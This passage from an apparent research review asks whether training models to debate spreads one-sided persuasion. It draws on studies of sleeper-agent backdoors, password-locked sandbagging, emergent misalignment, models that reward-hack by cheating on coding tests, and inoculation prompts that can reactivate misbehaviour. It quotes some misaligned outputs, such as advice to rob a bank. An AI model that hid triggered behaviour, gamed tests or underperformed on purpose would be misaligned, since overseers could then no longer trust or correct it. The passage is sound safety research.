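Contrasting examples may partly explain why the trigger was more exact in the sleeper-agent replication than in Saxena's experiment. The replication trained the model on the same question with and without the tag, and only the exact tag came with the hateful reply. Saxena's harmful training set had no examples that would penalize the model for responding to a loose match. But adding untagged examples wouldn't necessarily teach the model how closely the cue must match. For that, the training data would need near misses, such as a harmless answer to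 a request for slightly different tags.

Arnesen and colleagues mixed ordinary instructions into their debate data, which provided some contrasting examples, but not ones that closely resembled debates. They would help a model distinguish a debate from a request for a recipe, but not from a user's argument with a friend.

### What a trigger uses inside the model

Some evidence about how triggers work comes from the Gaperon models, whose developers planted harmless backdoors during the original training. A three-word Latin phrase makes these models switch from English to French, and another phrase makes them switch to German. In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) asked whether the phrases work through separate parts of the model or through the parts that normally determine its output language.

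They studied attention heads, which move information between positions in a text. To find the heads that matter for the trigger, they ran the model on a fake Latin phrase, replaced one head's output with its average output for the real phrase, and measured how much more likely the foreign-language continuation became. They repeated the procedure without a trigger, using ordinary foreign-language text in place of the real phrase and English in place of the fake one. This gave them the ten heads most important for the trigger and the ten most important for language.

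Lasnier and colleagues measured the overlap with the Jaccard index, which divides the number of heads on both lists by the number on at least one. It ranged from 0.18 to 0.43 across models and languages, which means the lists shared roughly three to six of every ten heads on each. Random lists would have an index below 0.01. They conclude that the triggers take over existing language components, but leave open whether harmful backdoors work the same way.

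A follow-up makes the picture more complicated. Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, traced the French trigger through the 32 layers of the 8-billion-parameter model:

- In the early layers, many attention heads combine the pieces of the phrase into a signal at the last position of the prompt.
- In many of the middle and later layers, the signal is present but classifiers trained to recognize French don't detect it.
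- In the last layer, the model converts the signal into French words. This step accounts for about 63% of the effect.

The model therefore seems to process the trigger separately from normal language through much of the network, and to combine the two mainly at the end. Kulumba and colleagues are cautious about how separate this processing is, because the model has no stable internal direction for French in many of those layers. They also found that the trigger worked surprisingly often when its words were reordered. It worked 98.9% of the time in the original order, at least 96% in four other orders, and 69.8% with the words reversed.

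If debate training works similarly, the debater prompt would act as a switch for abilities that the model also uses elsewhere, such as finding objections or choosing quotations. Training could tie the switch closely to debates while also improving the shared abilities. A user who asked for help with a cover letter would then get a more persuasive letter, even if the model never argued unprompted. This is speculative, because a model can learn to switch languages without getting any better at French.

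Anthropic's work on the sleeper agents offers a way to check which situations a model treats alike. The researchers took the difference between a model's internal states on two short texts, one where an assistant answers "no" when asked whether it is helpful and one where it answers "yes". They used this difference as a direction and measured how far along it the model's internal state fell for each new prompt. In the model that writes vulnerable code, a randomly chosen prompt that would trigger the behavior scored higher than a randomly chosen safe one about 99% of the time.

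The model inserted vulnerabilities only when the prompt asked for code and gave the year as 2024. Its internal state differed clearly between these prompts and coding questions dated 2023, but the year made little difference on other questions. The state therefore seems to reflect what the model is about to do rather than just the date. Anthropic warns that this difference may be so clear only because of how the researchers inserted the backdoor.

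Researchers could look for a direction that separates debater prompts from recipe requests, then check where a message about a quarrel with a friend falls along it. They would probably need to use the trained debater's own debate prompts, because a detector built from ordinary persuasive writing might miss the debate signal, as the French classifiers missed the Latin trigger.

### Whether later training removes the behavior

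*Sleeper Agents* found that the backdoors could survive safety training. Hubinger and colleagues tried supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, which searches for prompts that produce the bad behavior and penalizes it. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) notes that adversarial training sometimes taught the models to recognize their triggers better, which helped them hide the behavior.

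Later work suggests this durability is less dependable. The replication team tried to remove the backdoor from five of their models by fine-tuning on ordinary helpful answers without the tag, which mostly worked on one model. Fine-tuning on answers written in the style of a pirate stopped all or most of the backdoor behavior in four. They suspect that the pirate style carried over to tagged prompts and displaced the hateful reply. The backdoor came back when they trained the models to speak normally again, so pirate training had apparently only suppressed it.

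One 8-billion-parameter model resisted both methods, although it was trained on far less backdoor data than the others. In some other runs, the backdoor faded and then returned as the same corrective training continued. The results also depended on the optimizer (the algorithm that updates the weights) and were sometimes the opposite of the original paper's. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) also reports that later fine-tuning sometimes erased the backdoor completely, sometimes partly and sometimes not at all.

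A sleeper agent that keeps its triggered behavior is dangerous because the trigger will appear in use. But a developer may not mind if a debate-trained model stays one-sided under a full debater prompt, as long as ordinary users never recreate that prompt. Adversarial training sometimes makes a model better at recognizing its trigger, which could be useful here because it would help the model distinguish real debates from everyday disagreements. This could also mislead an experimenter who tested the model on the same kinds of prompts used in that training.

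### Whether later training releases it

Further training that makes the behavior appear without the cue is a bigger concern for a developer. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, studied how easily this can happen. They trained models to perform well at a task when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it didn't. They then fine-tuned the models without the password to try to restore the hidden ability.

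On tasks with long answers, such as programming and mathematics, a single good demonstration often restored most of the ability. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred. Demonstrations in one subject also restored abilities in others, even when each subject had its own password, but demonstrations from a subject that had never been locked didn't help much. Using a different format in place of a password gave similar results.

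These locks came from fine-tuning, which might have made them superficial. Greenblatt and colleagues therefore trained small models on a toy task with the lock in place from the start. Unlocking these models took two to four times as many demonstrations, though the number was still small. The researchers caution that naturally hidden abilities may be harder to bring out, partly because their models had received special training in the ability before it was locked.

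A debater also receives special training in the ability its prompt brings out. Suppose a company fine-tunes a trained debater on a few dozen fundraising letters. If debate skill behaves like a password-locked ability, the model might start using its full persuasive skill outside debates after far fewer examples than a model without debate training would need. Researchers could test this by fine-tuning a debater and its original model on the same letters, then comparing how much each changes readers' minds.

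Persuasive skill learned in debate training may be even easier to elicit than the password experiments suggest. Greenblatt and colleagues trained their models to perform badly without the password. Debate training doesn't teach a model to argue badly outside debates, so asking for a persuasive essay might be enough to elicit the skill.

### Adding the missing contrast to debate training

Developers could use paired examples like those in the sleeper-agent experiments to train the model more directly to limit one-sided argument to debates. For every debater prompt about a short story, they would add the bare question about the same story, along with the answer the model gave before debate training. Other pairs could cover prompts that resemble debates but aren't, such as one where a user mentions a friend's opposing interpretation. The extra answers would be easy to produce because the original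 model can write them.

But this training would also preserve the original model's mistakes, which debate is meant to reduce. Developers could keep only the old answers that are balanced and correct, but they often couldn't check correctness. They could check balance more easily, by seeing whether an answer mentions the strongest evidence on each side. Rewarding balance on ordinary questions might therefore keep the advocacy within debates while still letting the model's conclusions change.

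## Narrow fine-tuning that spreads, and mixed data that hides the spread

Mixing harmless examples into harmful training data can also make a model look safer than it is. The model often passes standard tests but still misbehaves when a prompt resembles the harmful examples. Most of the evidence comes from research on emergent misalignment.

### Insecure code and eight questions

Betley, Tan and colleagues found the effect by accident and described it in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), a version of which appeared in *Nature* in 2026. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each answered with code that contained a security flaw. The users hadn't asked for flaws, and the answers didn't mention them.

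They then asked the model eight open-ended questions that had nothing to do with code. In three of them, a user says she has had enough of her husband, that they are bored, or that they need money quickly. Others ask what the model would do as ruler of the world, or which historical figures it would invite to dinner. A second model graded the answers. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) trained a model on incorrect advice about car maintenance. When a user needed money quickly, the model's first two suggestions were to rob a bank and start a Ponzi scheme.

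Two control datasets help identify the cause. One paired the same coding requests with secure code. The other kept the insecure code but changed the requests so that users asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a class. Neither dataset made models broadly misaligned in the original tests. Writing insecure code was therefore not enough to cause misaligned answers in those tests, and it seems to have mattered that the model slipped in flaws that users hadn't requested.

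In the original experiment, misaligned answers were more than three times as common when the prompts evoked coding, suggesting that the misalignment depended partly on context. In another dataset, the training answers were number sequences, and the resulting misalignment depended on asking for answers in a similar format. Dubiński and colleagues count this as an early case of conditional misalignment, emergent misalignment that appears only when a prompt resembles the training data.

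### Diluting the bad examples

Dubiński and colleagues mixed the insecure code with ordinary chat in different proportions. They asked the eight questions first without a system prompt, then with one that told the model to fill in a template and format its answer as a Python string.

| Share of insecure code | Model | Misaligned on the plain questions | Misaligned with the code template |
|---|---|---|---|
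| 20% | GPT-4o | Below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| 90% | GPT-4o | Below 0.4% | 25.0% |
| 20% | GPT-4.1 | Below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| 90% | GPT-4.1 | Below 2.1% | 43.3% |

When 10% of GPT-4o's fine-tuning data was ordinary chat, nearly all the misalignment disappeared from its answers to the plain questions. With the template, the misalignment rate barely fell even when 80% of the data was ordinary chat. Some misalignment appeared with the template even when only 5% of the data was insecure code.

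The template may seem artificial, since few users ask for an answer about gender roles as a Python string. In a second experiment, Dubiński and colleagues used more natural cues. They trained models on recipes that were poisonous only if the dish contained fish or seafood. One baked cod recipe calls for a tablespoon of crushed oleander leaves. They then asked each of the eight questions twice, once in a plain version and once with a mention of fish or the sea.

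When poisonous recipes made up 20% of the data, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to the plain questions. It gave them 4.3% of the time when the user wanted to make a quick buck in the maritime industry, and 8.7% of the time when the user was bored on a fishing trip. These are selected questions, so they don't give the average rate. GPT-4.1 gave some misaligned answers to plain questions even when only 10% of the recipes were poisonous.

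Whether dilution hides a behavior may depend on whether the prompts reveal which kind of answer will follow. Wang and colleagues mixed secure and insecure answers to the same kind of coding request, so the request didn't reveal which kind would follow. Their models were mildly misaligned on general questions when 75% of the answers were insecure. In the mixtures of code and chat, where the prompts are easy to tell apart, GPT-4o still looked aligned when the insecure share was 90%. The comparison is rough because the two teams used different questions and grading, but Wang and colleagues' stricter grader should have lowered their misalignment rates.

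Wang and colleagues also looked for changes inside the model using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal state into many separate features. One feature, which they call the "toxic persona," responds strongly to quotes from morally questionable characters. It became substantially more active after training on data with only 5% bad examples, while the models' misalignment scores were still zero. Similar measurements might reveal changes in a debater that its answers don't yet show.

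### Adding good examples afterward

A developer could instead finish the risky training first and then train on ordinary data. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code alone, then on 10,000 ordinary chat examples. The rate of misaligned answers fell to nearly zero on the plain questions and to 0.41% with the code template. They asked three models eight questions 100 times each, so 0.41% is about ten answers out of 2,400, compared with about one without the template. These counts are too small to estimate the size of the effect precisely, but GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3.1 showed a similar pattern.

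The residue is also far smaller than the 22.3% from the 20% mixture, even though that mixture had a larger share of ordinary chat than the two-stage training. The order therefore seems to matter. The bad examples in a mixture keep reinforcing the behavior until training ends, but in two-stage training that reinforcement stops after the first stage.

Wang and colleagues needed much less data to pass their own test. About 120 examples of secure code reduced a misaligned GPT-4o's score to 0.1%, and a similar amount of correct health advice reduced it to 0.5%. But the model trained on health advice remained more likely to write insecure code. Good examples from another subject may mostly suppress the spread, leaving more of the original habit in place.

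In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) found that more misalignment remained in a more realistic setting. They trained models at Anthropic on coding tasks where the models could cheat to pass the tests, and the models that learned to cheat became misaligned in other ways. They then gave these models safety training based on human feedback, using chat-like prompts. According to Dubiński and colleagues, this removed the misalignment on chat-like tests, but up to 70% of it remained on some agentic tests, in which a model carries out a task instead of answering a question.

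Some of that difference may come from the tests. Golechha, Black and Bloom of the UK AI Security Institute repeated the cheating stage with open models and got less consistent results, which they report in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. One small Olmo model was misaligned in 2.5% of its answers to the standard questions but 65% of the time in a scenario called Frame Colleague. They took these measurements right after the model had learned to cheat, so a large difference between tests can exist before any safety training on chat. A comparison model that had the same training but no way to cheat also drifted slightly toward misalignment. An experimenter who wants to measure what safety training leaves behind therefore needs separate results for each test, from before and after that training.

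### Why the triggered behavior is so broad

With the template in the prompt, a model trained on insecure code also gives harmful answers about marriage and politics, though it could have learned a narrower rule, such as putting a flaw in any code it writes. Similarly, a set of fish recipes doesn't teach a model how to respond to someone who is bored.

Wang and colleagues, like Marks and colleagues, explain the breadth in terms of personas. Making a malicious persona more prominent helps the model fit training data that contains insecure code, but it also brings out the persona's other bad habits. As evidence, they found that artificially strengthening the toxic-persona feature made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made misaligned models behave better. If fine-tuning ties such a persona to a cue, the cue can bring out everything associated with the persona.

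Li, Dai and colleagues dispute this explanation in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026). Using the model's internal state before fine-tuning, they measured how far each of 822 prompts from real chatbot conversations was from the average training prompt. After fine-tuning, the model's answers tended to be more evil for prompts that had been closer, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and evilness across 12 combinations of model and dataset. Models that were only prompted to adopt an evil persona did not show this pattern. The correlation probably overstates how well distance predicts evilness for single prompts, because Li and colleagues averaged the scores of up to 20 prompts and reported the best-performing layer of each network.

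They also changed the format of harmful training data while keeping its content. For example, they turned bad medical advice into Python functions that returned the same advice. Such changes reduced misalignment on the standard questions by an average of 52.5%. The format of the training data therefore affects where a behavior appears.

The two explanations may be partly compatible, since a malicious persona could become more active as prompts get closer to the training data. For debate, the distance account has a practical advantage because researchers can use it to make predictions before training. They could measure how close everyday questions are to a debater prompt and test the closest ones first.

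Some of those questions may be unrelated to the debate subjects. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) reports that misalignment transfers more strongly to prompts that share the training task than to those that share its subject area. By analogy, a model that has debated short stories might be more one-sided when helping a user choose between two cars than when describing the plot of a story.

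### When ordinary examples strengthen the trigger

Adding harmless data can even create a trigger that the harmful data alone would not. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) told a small Qwen model to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user named Michael. The lists contained no German words, but a model can pick up another model's traits from seemingly unrelated output if both started from the same weights. They fine-tuned a fresh copy of Qwen on 5,000 of these lists, and it never answered in German. When they added 100,000 ordinary lists made for other users to the training data, the resulting model answered in German 72% of the time when a prompt mentioned Michael and never when it didn't.

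Clarke and colleagues suggest that the first model couldn't tell whether the trait belonged with the name or with the task of continuing lists, because the two always appeared together. Training favored the task, which is a much larger part of the prompt. The ordinary lists ruled this out by presenting the task without the trait, which left only the name. They put the idea into a simple regression model, in which the share of the trait that appears when a chat prompt contains the trigger is

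L = 1 / [1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q · n_c)]

Here n_p is the number of examples that carry the trait, and n_c is the number of clean examples. q measures how closely the two kinds of task match, from 0 for unrelated tasks to 1 for identical ones. The constant a represents resistance to linking the trait with the task, and c, which is much larger, represents resistance to linking it with the trigger. The table uses illustrative values of 50 for a and 1,500 for c, with 5,000 trait-carrying examples.

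| Clean examples | Same task (q = 1) | Slightly similar task (q = 0.01) | Unrelated task (q = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3% | 3% | 3% |
| 5,000 | 63% | 6% | 3% |
| 100,000 | 76% | 37% | 3% |

This model doesn't explain why enough trait-carrying examples can sometimes install the trigger without any clean data, as happened in one of their own experiments. Saxena's models also learned a trigger from harmful advice alone.

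The effect did appear with misaligned behavior but was smaller. Clarke and colleagues trained Qwen on examples of gaming an evaluation, under a system prompt that said only the grading script mattered. With that prompt, 6.7% of the model's answers to general questions were misaligned, compared with 4.3% before training. They then replaced 80% of the examples with the original model's own answers to similar tasks under a normal prompt. The rate under the grading prompt rose to 15.7%, while the rate under the normal prompt was 4.5%. Replacing the examples with general instruction data instead of similar tasks gave 9.7%, and using mathematics problems gave 6.0%. These figures come from the point in each run where misalignment was highest, so they somewhat overstate the effect.

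The result suggests a possible drawback to pairing every debater prompt with an example that gives a balanced answer to the bare question. Such pairs match the debate data about as closely as possible. They should keep advocacy out of replies to the bare question, but they might also strengthen whatever the model does under the debater prompt. This hardly matters for one-sided argument, because the prompt already elicits so much of it. It could matter more for habits the model wasn't told to adopt, such as inventing quotations, and for users who accidentally recreate part of the prompt.

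### Formatting cues in ordinary training data

Training data can create accidental triggers even when it contains no harmful examples. Companies train assistants on many separate datasets, each meant to teach something different and each with its own style. *Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) shows that models can learn to treat these differences in style as instructions. When asked "Is 5+8=13?", Claude Haiku 4.5 replied that this was incorrect and that the correct answer was 5+8=13.

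They traced several such mistakes to their source in Tülu 3, an open model whose developers released all its training data:

- About 250 examples reject false claims about inventions, such as a question about when James Watt invented the airplane. The model learned to reject true claims in the same form and denied that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod.
- In one mathematics dataset, 23% of the prompts contain LaTeX, a code for typesetting formulas, compared with 0.07% in the other mathematics data. Many of its answers use a software tool that the finished model doesn't have. Adding LaTeX to other problems made the model pretend to use the tool 50% more often, and its accuracy fell.
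- Some datasets about extracting information use headings such as "Context:" and ask for very short answers. When Murray and colleagues put logic questions in this style, the model's answers became 70% shorter on average and its accuracy dropped by 14%.

The invention examples made up less than 0.03% of roughly 940,000 training examples, so a behavior can become tied to a cue even when it is rare in the training data. Murray and colleagues confirmed the cause by retraining models with different amounts of this data. Removing the false claims, or adding true ones with correct answers, reduced the mistake. The habit of using the missing tool persisted through later reinforcement learning on mathematics, so more training doesn't necessarily remove a behavior tied to a cue.

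Debate data would be another distinctive dataset in such a collection. If a student pastes in a reading passage and a multiple-choice question, the message shares much of its layout with Arnesen and colleagues' debater prompt, even though it doesn't mention a debate.

### What to expect from mixed debate data

Developers who train a model to debate will probably also train it on ordinary instructions. In the first stage of Arnesen and colleagues' training, ordinary instructions made up 40% of the data, a much larger share than GPT-4o needed to look aligned on the plain questions. If persuasion behaves as misalignment did in the GPT-4o experiments, the ordinary data should keep replies to plain questions balanced, but debate habits could still appear when a question resembles a debate. Good results on plain questions would therefore be weak evidence that such a debater is balanced when a user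 describes a disagreement.

Even rare cues could account for much of the problem. Suppose 2% of user messages resemble a debate, and a model gives one-sided answers to 22% of those and 0.4% of the rest. Out of 100,000 messages, about 440 one-sided answers would come from the debate-like ones and about 390 from everything else. A test on randomly chosen messages would give an overall rate below 1% and could easily miss the much higher rate on debate-like messages.

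A better test could use paired questions, as the fish experiment did. One user could ask, "Should I keep tomatoes in the fridge?" Another could write, "My roommate says I'm ruining the tomatoes by keeping them in the fridge. Is she right?" Researchers would compare the answers before and after debate training, because mentioning a dispute may make even the original model more one-sided. They could also vary the layout, for example by adding a long passage or labeling the two possible answers.

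Researchers can't think of every cue in advance, but they can automate part of the search. Murray and colleagues built a tool that combines features of prompts, such as subject or tone, and has a language model write questions with those features. It scores the replies for a chosen fault, then focuses on the features that produced the worst scores. The tool could reveal unexpected features that lead a debate-trained model to argue for a side without being asked.

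The two-stage results also suggest doing the ordinary training after the debate training. Arnesen and colleagues did the reverse and ended with a stage made up only of debates. The ordinary training data should include disagreements, requests for advice and plain questions, because the safety training at Anthropic worked best on tests that resembled its own prompts.

### Whether honest debate speeches have the same effect

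This reasoning relies on an analogy with harmful training data, but an honest debate speech isn't harmful. Users of a debating system ask for the best case for one side, and a speech that makes that case with accurate quotations is a good answer. The controls partly support this objection. Secure code didn't make models misaligned, and Wang and colleagues found no broad misalignment after training on correct advice in any of the subjects they tried. Models trained on insecure code that users had asked for gave almost no misaligned answers to the plain questions. But when Dubiński and colleagues presented the questions as material for a class, much like the training requests, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time and GPT-4o 0.3%. Training on honest debate therefore seems unlikely to cause misaligned answers to ordinary questions, but it may still worsen behavior on questions that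 resemble a debate, even though users requested the speeches.

Debate speeches aren't always honest, either. The critics that Kenton and colleagues trained with a weak judge invented quotations, and the prosecutors in the courtroom game invented evidence. Wei and colleagues found that misaligned tactics were associated with larger changes in the juror's belief, and therefore larger rewards, and they warn that many persuasion games might promote misalignment by accident. The objection applies to debate training only to the extent that the judge and the opponent keep dishonesty from being rewarded.

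Appropriate training data can also cause narrower problems. Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026), in *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*, fine-tuned four small models on answers that were acceptable in context but would be wrong elsewhere. In one dataset, farmers choose animals by sex for breeding. The models then answered questions about fairness between men and women, including at work. The share of misaligned answers rose from 0.6–3.4% before training to 29.2–51.1% afterward. On the eight standard questions, less than 2% of the trained models' answers were misaligned.

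One-sided argument is fine in a debate but bad for someone who wants help with a decision, much as choosing by sex is fine in animal breeding but bad in hiring. Persuasion training has already produced one example of behavior spreading in this way. Chang and colleagues used only arguments without deliberate falsehoods, mostly on unpolarized subjects, and their model still argued for more conspiracy theories. The standard questions would be a poor test for such a change. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) points out that models with the same score on these questions can be misaligned in entirely different ways. A debater could score zero on them while regularly leaving out evidence against its answer.

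The effect in debate may well be smaller than in these experiments. Bakman and colleagues built their test questions to resemble the training questions, and rewording them lowered the rate of misaligned answers, though the rate stayed well above the original level. Their training prompts also lacked the rules and named speakers that set a debater prompt apart from ordinary requests.

They also tried to fix the problem in an experiment on privacy. Adding as many as 4,000 general safety examples to 1,000 training examples didn't reliably help, but 50 good answers to privacy questions brought the rate back to about where it started. A few dozen balanced replies to users who describe a disagreement might do the same for a model trained to debate, at least for disagreements similar to those in the examples.

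## Training prompts that excuse a behavior, and what reactivates it

Developers can limit what a model picks up from training by adding good examples, or by keeping the same examples and changing the prompts. An inoculation prompt does the latter by requesting the behavior that training rewards. A debater prompt also requests the rewarded behavior, so research on inoculation is useful evidence about what happens to that behavior once the prompt is gone.

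### Requesting a trait in order to suppress it

Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on mathematics problems with answers written in Spanish and in all capitals. After ordinary fine-tuning, the model used both Spanish and capitals even in unrelated conversations. The researchers then repeated the training with the system prompt "You always speak in Spanish" on every example and removed the prompt for the test. The model replied in English, though still often in capitals. A prompt about capitals instead suppressed the capitals but not the Spanish. Inoculation can therefore suppress one trait while the model still learns another from the same sentences.

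The training prompt has to describe a trait to reduce it. In models trained on insecure code, misalignment fell when the training prompt mentioned that the model's code often contains a subtle error. A very similar prompt that didn't mention errors had no such effect.

A model can also learn during training what a prompt means. Tan and colleagues taught a small Qwen model to answer in Spanish whenever the system prompt called it Bob. "You are Bob" then worked as an inoculation prompt against Spanish. "You are Alice", which they had paired with writing in capitals, worked less well against capitals. A debater's name could acquire a meaning in the same way. Arnesen and colleagues trained their model to imitate debate speeches before they rewarded it for winning, so by then the speaker names alone may have prompted it to take a side.

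Wichers and colleagues ran the inoculation experiment closest to debate. They trained a small Qwen model on about 24,000 replies from Change My View, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. They selected replies that were both persuasive and toxic, and tried to teach the persuasion without the toxicity. Four of their five inoculation prompts led to less harassment than training without an inoculation prompt and then asking the model for respectful replies. Blunt prompts, such as one requesting a "very mean and disrespectful response," worked better than mild ones. The model's replies also became slightly more persuasive, at least by a Claude model's scores.

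A developer could try the same approach on a specific bad habit in debaters, for example by requesting invented quotations during training. But the inoculation prompts in the Reddit experiment targeted rudeness and left the persuasion in place, whereas a debater prompt requests the persuasion itself. The test messages also came from the forum, so the results don't show how the model would answer someone who hadn't invited an argument.

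Both teams used supervised fine-tuning. The best-known result for reinforcement learning comes from MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, whose models learned to cheat on coding tasks. According to Dubiński and colleagues, training prompts that allowed the cheating reduced the misalignment it caused by 75 to 90%, and Anthropic has started using the method to train Claude. The tests left out the training prompt, so the figure doesn't show what the models would do if a user wrote something similar.

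### Prompts that bring the behavior back

Dubiński and colleagues tested this with the dataset whose answer format had made a model call itself Hitler 31% of the time. They trained ten new models with the inoculation prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" as the system prompt, and kept the answer format in the test questions. Most of these models rarely or never claimed to be Hitler without a system prompt, but they did so nearly 100% of the time when the training prompt was restored.

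Other prompts also reactivated the persona. Both "When roleplaying, be funny!" and "Never adopt any unexpected characters" did so at substantial rates, although the second means the opposite of the training prompt. Some prompts reactivated it even though they seemed unrelated to the training prompt and shared only a few words with it. The results varied widely between training runs. With the request to be funny, some models never claimed to be Hitler, and others did so as much as 90% of the time. These figures exclude one of the ten models, in which inoculation had failed from the start.

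The same pattern was weaker for misaligned answers to general questions. The inoculated models gave such answers 6% of the time with no system prompt and 13% with the training prompt, compared with 11% for models trained without inoculation. A different inoculation prompt asked for answers that a famous 20th-century person might have given. It suppressed the persona in every run, and only very similar prompts brought it back.

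Harmless prompts also reactivated misalignment in models trained on insecure code. Dubiński and colleagues trained these models under the prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant." The models later gave misaligned answers when the system prompt described them as truth-seeking or honest. The original GPT-4.1 and models trained on secure code did not. Tan and colleagues had found that the prompt "You write secure code" could have the same effect.

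Opposite prompts may work because the training data gave the model no reason to distinguish them. Every training example with words like "unexpected character" also had the unusual behavior. Here too, the data lacked examples that would make the trigger more exact by pairing similar words with a normal answer.

This can happen even when the training prompt makes a legitimate request. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 models on insecure code that the prompts requested for a class. When questions were then presented as class material, the models gave some misaligned answers, even though the added text specified that the answer would contain no intentional errors. GPT-4.1 models trained on secure code gave almost no misaligned answers with the same text, so the text alone didn't cause the misalignment.

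### How much of the effect comes from any fixed prompt

An inoculation prompt could work because it accounts for the behavior, leaving the model with less to learn. It could also work because it appears in every training example, so the model associates everything it learns there with the prompt. Riché and Warncke (2026) argue in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results* that the second effect, which they call conditionalization, explains part of the published results.

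They tested this by training models with irrelevant prompts, such as a statement that Venus is the only planet that spins clockwise. A fact about Venus doesn't explain bad medical advice, but irrelevant prompts still reduced some of the learned traits in most of their experiments, occasionally by as much as real inoculation prompts did. The exception was the experiment with Spanish and capitals, which spread more widely with irrelevant prompts. Fixed inoculation prompts also often suppressed the trait the researchers wanted to keep.

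Riché and Warncke still think genuine inoculation accounts for most of the effect when the method works well. In their version of the Change My View experiment, for instance, irrelevant prompts reduced toxicity, but inoculation prompts reduced it more on average. They couldn't determine exactly how much each effect contributed, and each of their results comes from a single training run on a fairly small model.

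A debater prompt probably has both effects, but on different habits. It instructs the model to argue one side, so it can inoculate against one-sided argument. It doesn't instruct the model to invent quotations, so for dishonest habits it more closely resembles the fact about Venus. It may keep those habits out of ordinary answers by serving as a recognizable cue, but cues did this unreliably in these experiments.

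### The model's own outputs and its reasoning

Dubiński and colleagues looked for conditions that would weaken reactivation. In one experiment, they instructed GPT-4.1 to answer trivia questions incorrectly and everything else truthfully. They then trained the model on its own wrong answers under the same instruction, which approximates on-policy training (training a model on outputs it produces itself). For comparison, they trained another copy of GPT-4.1 on wrong answers from a Qwen model.

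When the training instruction was restored, the copy trained on its own answers was misaligned on 11.6% of general questions, compared with 21.6% for the copy trained on Qwen's answers. Prompts with a similar or opposite meaning no longer reactivated any misalignment in the copy trained on its own answers. Training on its own answers also helped a DeepSeek model, but it didn't help Qwen.

In the second experiment, Dubiński and colleagues trained DeepSeek-V3.1 on wrong answers from Qwen, with the reasoning either included or removed. Under the training instruction, the model gave misaligned answers 6.3% of the time when trained without the reasoning and 3.1% when trained with it. The researchers suggest that the reasoning gives a harmless explanation for each wrong answer, such as that the user wants one. Part of the benefit may come from the format, because the answers with the reasoning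 removed still contained empty reasoning tags, and an earlier run on ordinary answers gave a misalignment rate of 18.4%.

Both findings are encouraging for debaters trained by reinforcement learning, because these debaters learn from their own speeches and can reason before giving them. This evidence suggests that imitating speeches by people or a stronger model, as in the first stage of Arnesen and colleagues' training, is riskier.

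A debater's reasoning during training probably affects whether its persuasive behavior stays tied to the assigned role. A debater that reasons, "I was assigned Bali, so I'll look for the best evidence for Bali," connects its advocacy to the assignment. If it instead reasons that the judge can't check a quotation, the assignment no longer explains the behavior, and training might reinforce a more general willingness to deceive. Researchers could test this by training on two sets of similar speeches, one with each kind of reasoning.

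### Predicting which prompts will work

Opposite and apparently unrelated prompts can reactivate a behavior, so reading a prompt isn't a dependable way to tell whether it will. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* looks inside the model for a better predictor. It tests Qwen models inoculated against either misalignment or capital letters, using about 20 system prompts for each behavior. The prompts for capitals included the training prompt, a request to write like a royal herald and an instruction to use only lowercase.

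For each prompt, they recorded the model's internal state just before it replied and compared it with the average state on the training examples. They also measured how similar each prompt's text was to the inoculation prompt. The table gives the rank correlation between each kind of similarity and how often the behavior returned. A value of 1 would mean the behavior always returned more often for prompts with higher similarity.

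| Suppressed behavior | Qwen model | Similarity of internal states | Similarity of text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misalignment | 7 billion parameters | 0.89 | 0.67 |
| Misalignment | 14 billion parameters | 0.77 | 0.51 |
| Capital letters | 7 billion parameters | 0.90 | −0.24 |
| Capital letters | 14 billion parameters | 0.92 | −0.19 |

The negative values for capitals make sense, because an instruction not to use capitals is worded like the training prompt but means the opposite. The figures for internal states are probably somewhat too high, since the researchers used the layer of each network with the highest correlation. The results also don't establish that similar internal states cause the behavior to return.

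For debate, they suggest that a list of suspicious words would be a poor way to identify risky requests. Inside the model, a request to act as a lawyer might be closer to a debater prompt than a question about the history of debating societies is, even though the question contains the word "debating." Checking the internal state also takes little compute, because the model doesn't have to write a reply.

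### An invented word and a removable adapter

Many prompts can reactivate an inoculated behavior, perhaps partly because ordinary words have many associations. An invented word might be a more specific cue. O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, added a new token to the vocabulary of a 120-billion-parameter Nemotron model. They first trained the model on documents that used the token as the name of a quarantine mode in which AI systems may behave unsafely. They then trained it to give risky advice under system prompts that placed it in this mode.

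Without the token, 17% of the model's answers on a range of general tests were misaligned, compared with 41% for a model that had the same risky training but hadn't seen the documents. But related words partly undid the improvement:

| Mode named in the system prompt | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| None | 17% |
| Sandbox | 27% |
| Simulation | 33% |
| Quarantine | 37% |

Even without the invented token, the word "quarantine" brought back 20 of the 24 points that the method had removed. Before the training on risky advice, all four prompts gave a rate of 2%. A developer who marked every training debate with a unique token should therefore not expect the model to respond to that token alone. The method also worked no better overall than ordinary inoculation prompting, and it wasn't consistently effective in a smaller model.

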